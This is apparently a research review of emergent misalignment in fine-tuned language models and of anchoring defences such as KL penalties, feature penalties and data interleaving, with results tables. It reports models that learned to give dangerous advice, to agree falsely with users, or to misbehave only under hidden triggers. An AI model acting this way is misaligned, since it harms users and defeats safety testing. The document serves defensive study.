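Emergent misalignment is a useful test of anchoring because the harm appears on prompts unrelated to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned language models, including GPT-4o, to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The fine-tuned models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of replies to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of replies to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the models seem to have learned from the apparent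 intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

Later experiments repeat this kind of training with some anchor to the original model, then check whether the harm still spreads.

### A KL penalty and its competitors

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They fine-tuned the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on four datasets, one of insecure code and one each of harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples whose harm was subtle enough to escape casual notice.

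The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.1 and compared the model with the original on the harmful training examples themselves. Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. The added direction is removed after training. Inoculation prompting does something similar with a system prompt during training that tells the model it is evil and malicious. LDIFS penalises changes in internal activations. Interleaving adds harmless conversations to the training data, in this case 5% extra.

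Kaczér and colleagues also devised a way to choose those conversations, called Interleaving++. It measures how badly several deliberately misaligned models predict each answer, compared with the original model, and scores the conversation as

(L_misaligned − L_original) / (L_original + ε)

where L is the average prediction loss per token and ε is a small constant. The method keeps the highest-scoring conversations but drops refusals, because too many of them made the model's other answers less coherent. The misaligned models came from other datasets, so the method needs no advance knowledge of the data a customer will upload.

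The test had eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table shows averages over the four datasets, with the 7B model first and the 32B model second.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject |
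|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8%, 30.3% | 18.1%, 7.7% | 35.7%, 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6%, 2.8% | 1.3%, 0% | 19.2%, 18.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8%, 0.6% | 4.1%, 0.2% | 22.8%, 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5%, 4.5% | 14.0%, 6.1% | 34.6%, 31.7% |
| Interleaving | 2.2%, 5.2% | 18.5%, 7.4% | 35.5%, 41.2% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0%, 4.5% | 13.4%, 7.7% | 36.3%, 40.7% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment at both model sizes and left the fewest incoherent answers. In the 32B model, it beat Interleaving++ on three of the four datasets. LDIFS, which the table omits, had almost no effect on the 7B model.

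Kaczér and colleagues still rank Interleaving++ first overall, because models trained with it learned the task about as well as undefended ones. They count harmful answers in the trained subject as successful learning, which is a fair way to test whether a defence blocks learning in general. But a developer who wants a safe model would welcome the KL penalty's drop from 36% to 19%.

The penalty's drawback is clearer on harmless tasks. One was algebra with the symbols swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Training without a defense raised accuracy to between 30% and 38% on the three swapped-symbol versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, the same as before training.

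The size of the coefficient doesn't fully explain this failure. Suppose the training loss and the penalty are both averages over tokens, with KL averaged under the reference policy. The combined loss is then lowest when the model predicts

(all probability on the correct token + 0.1 · π₀) / 1.1

which gives the correct token a probability of at least 91%. If the KL is averaged under the fine-tuned policy instead, a correct token that starts at one in a thousand should reach about 97%. So either the penalty slowed learning too much for a single pass through the data, or it was stronger in practice than its coefficient suggests.

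Performance suffered less on more realistic tasks. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language rare in training data, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3B model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, accuracy fell to 61.3%, below its starting point. Persona vectors did worse on this task, cutting accuracy to 38.3% at the strength that had worked best against misalignment.

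Most of these figures come from single runs, and the misalignment rates depend on the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that rates shift substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers, and that a general loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the answers with GPT-4o, the scores changed but the ranking of methods stayed the same.

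Training less may keep a model close to the original with little loss of task performance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping early can preserve both task performance and alignment. The researchers had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

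### Anchoring on separate examples of good behaviour

Kaczér and colleagues measured KL on the same examples that taught the harm. A developer can instead measure it on prompts where behaviour should stay the same:

loss = task loss + β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) ) ]

where the prompts x come from a separate alignment dataset. One group of researchers tried this on Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers as the alignment data. They compared seven ways of using such data. Some added the examples to the training mix, with or without extra weight. Others penalised changes in internal activations, or removed the part of each update that lay along the gradient from the alignment examples.

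The plain KL penalty did better than the more elaborate methods. It also did better than training directly on the alignment examples, which overfitted to them. The researchers think this is because direct training teaches the model to reproduce 300 particular answers, whereas the KL penalty compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the original model's. The quality of the answers may also have mattered, because they came from a dataset of ranked pairs in which the better answer was sometimes still not very good.

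Every method involved a trade-off, including KL. The settings that best preserved good behaviour elsewhere also reduced how much the model learned.

The same group found a subtler case in a 2B Gemma model trained on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some problems, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users, even when they proposed wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities or medicine. Alignment data that showed an assistant correcting people about capital cities did little to prevent false agreement on greatest-common-divisor questions. Only alignment data on the same kind of problem prevented it. The confidence intervals in this experiment were wide.

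The researchers illustrated the problem of coverage with a toy task. They taught the Gemma model a rule for colouring points that applied regardless of the trigger word given with each point. When they then reversed the colours for one category of words, accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. Adding training examples with a single word from another category restored the rule for that word but hardly helped with the rest. With five words, the benefit began to spread to other categories. An anchor dataset therefore needs variety, as the earlier argument about the choice of prompts suggests.

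### A model that is harmful on one subject only

A KL penalty can also help build a harmful model. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally, to compare with a generally misaligned one.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were also misaligned. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't separate the two behaviours. General misalignment still appeared when a sixth of the data was bad. It disappeared only at one bad example to twelve good ones, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

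The KL penalty succeeded where mixing had failed. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one on another subject, such as finance. These parallel examples had a mixture of good and bad answers, and the penalty kept the model's predictions on them close to the original model's. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty worked whether the researchers trained a single vector added to the activations or a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra weights.

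The anchor worked as intended on the prompts it covered, but it did nothing to counteract the bad medical advice. A patient would be no safer with this model than with the generally misaligned one.

The confinement was also fragile. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, the models became generally misaligned again. A model trained with a weaker penalty could learn general misalignment without showing it on the general questions, but multiplying the fine-tuned weights by a larger factor revealed it. Models trained with a stronger penalty passed this test. Other developers could use it to check whether an anchor has removed a behaviour or only suppressed it.

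General misalignment returns because it fits the training data better. The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one with a smaller weight change, and it degraded less when the researchers added noise to the weights. One participant in a discussion of the post suggested that this is because a narrowly harmful model has to distinguish medical questions from others, which can be difficult when, for example, a question about jaw pain might be dental. If the model assigns only a 95% probability to the question being medical, it has to keep some probability on a good answer, which increases the training loss. A model that is harmful everywhere avoids this penalty. The researchers had not yet tested this idea.

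They also found that the general solution was about twice as far from the original model in KL, on both medical and general questions. That may help explain why Kaczér and colleagues' penalty worked even though it covered only the harmful training examples. If general misalignment moves the model further in KL on those examples than narrow misalignment does, penalising KL on them favours narrow misalignment. But the general solution had also learned the medical task better, which could account for some of the extra distance.

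Ordinary safety tests can easily miss a confined failure. If a model fails only on medical questions, a tester who asks about politics, money and boredom will find nothing wrong with it. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with a different defence, in which they mixed harmless conversations into the insecure code used to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. When a system prompt required the answers to the same questions to be in the form of a Python string, the rates at the 90% mix rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

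The trigger can be innocent. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes that contained poison only when they also contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations also looked safe on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure-code data.

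Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties or Interleaving++, so these methods may not share this weakness to the same degree. But Interleaving++ also mixes in harmless data, and its low rates on general questions don't rule out a hidden trigger. A developer who uses either method should repeat the safety tests with prompts that match the subject matter and format of the fine-tuning data.

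### Anchors on activations and weights

If a few internal features cause most of the misalignment, an anchor could hold those features fixed and let the rest of the model learn freely. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried this in *BLOCK-EM*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into tens of thousands of more interpretable features, to compare the original model with a copy misaligned by training on bad financial advice. They then selected the 20 features that were most effective at both causing misalignment in the original when strengthened and repairing the misaligned copy when pushed the other way.

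During fine-tuning, their penalty applies only when one of these features moves in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z and z₀ are its activations in the fine-tuned and original models. If the original activation is 2, a rise to 5 adds 9 to the penalty, and a fall to 1 adds nothing. Features that weaken with misalignment get the mirror image of this rule.

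Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of answers misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with little effect on coherence. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of data. Across six subjects, including law, health and vulnerable code, one setting cut misalignment by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the trained task by 4%. Choosing random features instead had little or no effect. Across a range of strengths, the method gave a better trade-off than KL, inoculation prompting or persona vectors.

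Those results come from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze every layer after the penalised one, so its return did not depend on changes to later layers. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment, which had apparently returned through other features in that layer or earlier ones. When they repeated the longer run with newly discovered features added to the penalty, misalignment stayed lower.

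A more direct intervention is to remove the relevant directions from the activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* did this throughout the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had almost no effect, with misalignment still at 26.6%. The directions existed before fine-tuning, since adding them to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

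This is one reason to doubt that limits on weight changes will prevent emergent misalignment. Another is that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment needed a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment, so a penalty on the size of the change might favour the general kind. Latif and colleagues did find a weight anchor helpful, but for a different problem, since their training data rewarded refusals and did not teach harm.

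Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue for constraining weights and activations together. For a layer with weights W and input h, they approximate the change in its output, before the layer's nonlinearity, as

W₀ · Δh + ΔW · h₀

The first term comes from a changed input and the second from changed weights. The argument that limiting one leaves the other free applies to methods that constrain only some of the weights, including the paper's own. It doesn't hold for weight constraints in general, because if no weight in the network changed, the same prompt would produce the same activations in every layer and Δh would be zero.

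Their weight constraint applies to one matrix in each layer's feed-forward block. They run harmful prompts that the original model refuses, collect the inputs X to that matrix, and allow only updates ΔW for which ΔW · X is close to zero, which keeps the matrix's outputs for those inputs nearly unchanged. This guarantee weakens once changes to other weights alter the inputs. The activation constraint therefore penalises changes in features linked to refusals, again on harmful prompts.

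After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks (classifying film reviews and news, and solving school mathematics problems), all four tested models answered many harmful requests. The table gives the average share of responses that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 24.2% |
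| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 10.1% |

Average accuracy on the tasks stayed about the same or improved slightly. Each constraint helped alone, and combining them worked best. Protection weakened as the data became more harmful. When half of the film-review dataset was harmful, 30.8% of Llama-2's responses were unsafe, compared with 82.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues did not compare their method with a KL penalty, and they tested for lost refusals but not for emergent misalignment. Their method also anchors behaviour only on harmful prompts, so it gives no particular protection against misaligned answers to harmless prompts.

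### Traits hidden in the training data

All the datasets so far contained harm that a careful reader could find. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait. For example, a model with a system prompt telling it to love owls generates lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, trained on those lists, then shows a stronger preference for owls. Filtering the text doesn't help much, so anchoring to the original model is an attractive defence.

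Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned from number lists or worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written by a copy of itself with a favourite animal. The penalty was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, averaged under the original model and measured on the training texts. It stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then faded to zero.

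Ordinary fine-tuning on number lists raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the penalty cut this rise to 0.2. With mathematics solutions, the penalty cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain in mathematics accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. The effect was strongest in Gemma-3-4B trained on mathematics solutions, where the rise was still 4.1 points with the penalty, compared with 13.3 without it. Stopping training when validation loss levelled off did not prevent the transfer.

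A second experiment compared schedules for the penalty. A teacher model solved the mathematics problems in French, and the researchers checked whether a 1.5B Qwen2.5 student then answered English questions in French. Before training, the student solved 29.3% of the problems, and a classifier labelled 5.5% of its answers as French.

| KL penalty | Answers in French, averaged over training | Mathematics accuracy |
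|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Full in the first pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Yanagisawa and colleagues conclude that a penalty works best early in training. Their measure of the trait favours early penalties because it averages over the whole run. Even if a penalty in the last pass removes the trait, the average still includes the first two passes. The accuracy figures are better evidence, since models also learned much more with early penalties than with late or constant ones.

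The trait stayed low after the penalty had faded, which is surprising because general misalignment came back when Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed their penalty. Training on bad medical advice may push a model towards general misalignment harder than training on French solutions pushes it towards answering English questions in French. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment through unrelated data, but could not do so reliably enough to test whether their schedule would prevent it.

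Other ways of restraining a model can make the problem worse. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the forms of regularisation it studied strengthened the transfer of hidden biases, such as a preference for one animal. Transfer was strongest in the lowest-rank adapters, which can make only the simplest changes to the model, once the researchers had tuned the learning rate for each rank. The proposed explanation is that such a preference is a simple change, so a constraint that favours simple changes also favours the bias. A KL penalty depends on how much the model's behaviour changes, not on how simple the change is, which may be why it helped in the other experiments.

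### Rare failures, long runs and larger models

The failures in these experiments were common without an anchor. Cutting misalignment from 30% to 3% is useful, but it is little evidence that the same anchor would keep a one-in-a-million failure rare. The tests are also too small to check whether it would. Kaczér and colleagues' percentages for the 32B models trained with the KL penalty fit about 240 answers per model. The model trained on insecure code with the penalty gave no misaligned answers, but zero out of 240 is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%, and those answers covered only eight distinct questions.

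The experiments also mostly compare penalty strengths rather than the KL divergence each model reached, so they are weak evidence about whether closeness itself predicts safety.

In the safety tests, the models answered questions in writing, usually with a single reply. None of the anchored models had to operate a computer for thousands of steps, where small changes can accumulate and an agent may fail to undo its mistakes. Only Kaczér and colleagues' mathematics experiment used reinforcement learning in these comparisons. It measured whether the defences interfered with learning and did not include a dataset that causes misalignment.

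The largest model that Kaczér and colleagues anchored had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026 probably have. Their results at two model sizes give only weak evidence about the effect of scale. Without a defense, misalignment rose from 19% in the 7B model to 30% in the 32B model. With the KL penalty, it rose from 1.6% to 2.8%. With Interleaving++, it rose from 1.0% to 4.5%, although adding more selected data lowered it again. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and found that contextual triggers elicited misalignment in both, but they did not try to prevent it with a KL anchor.
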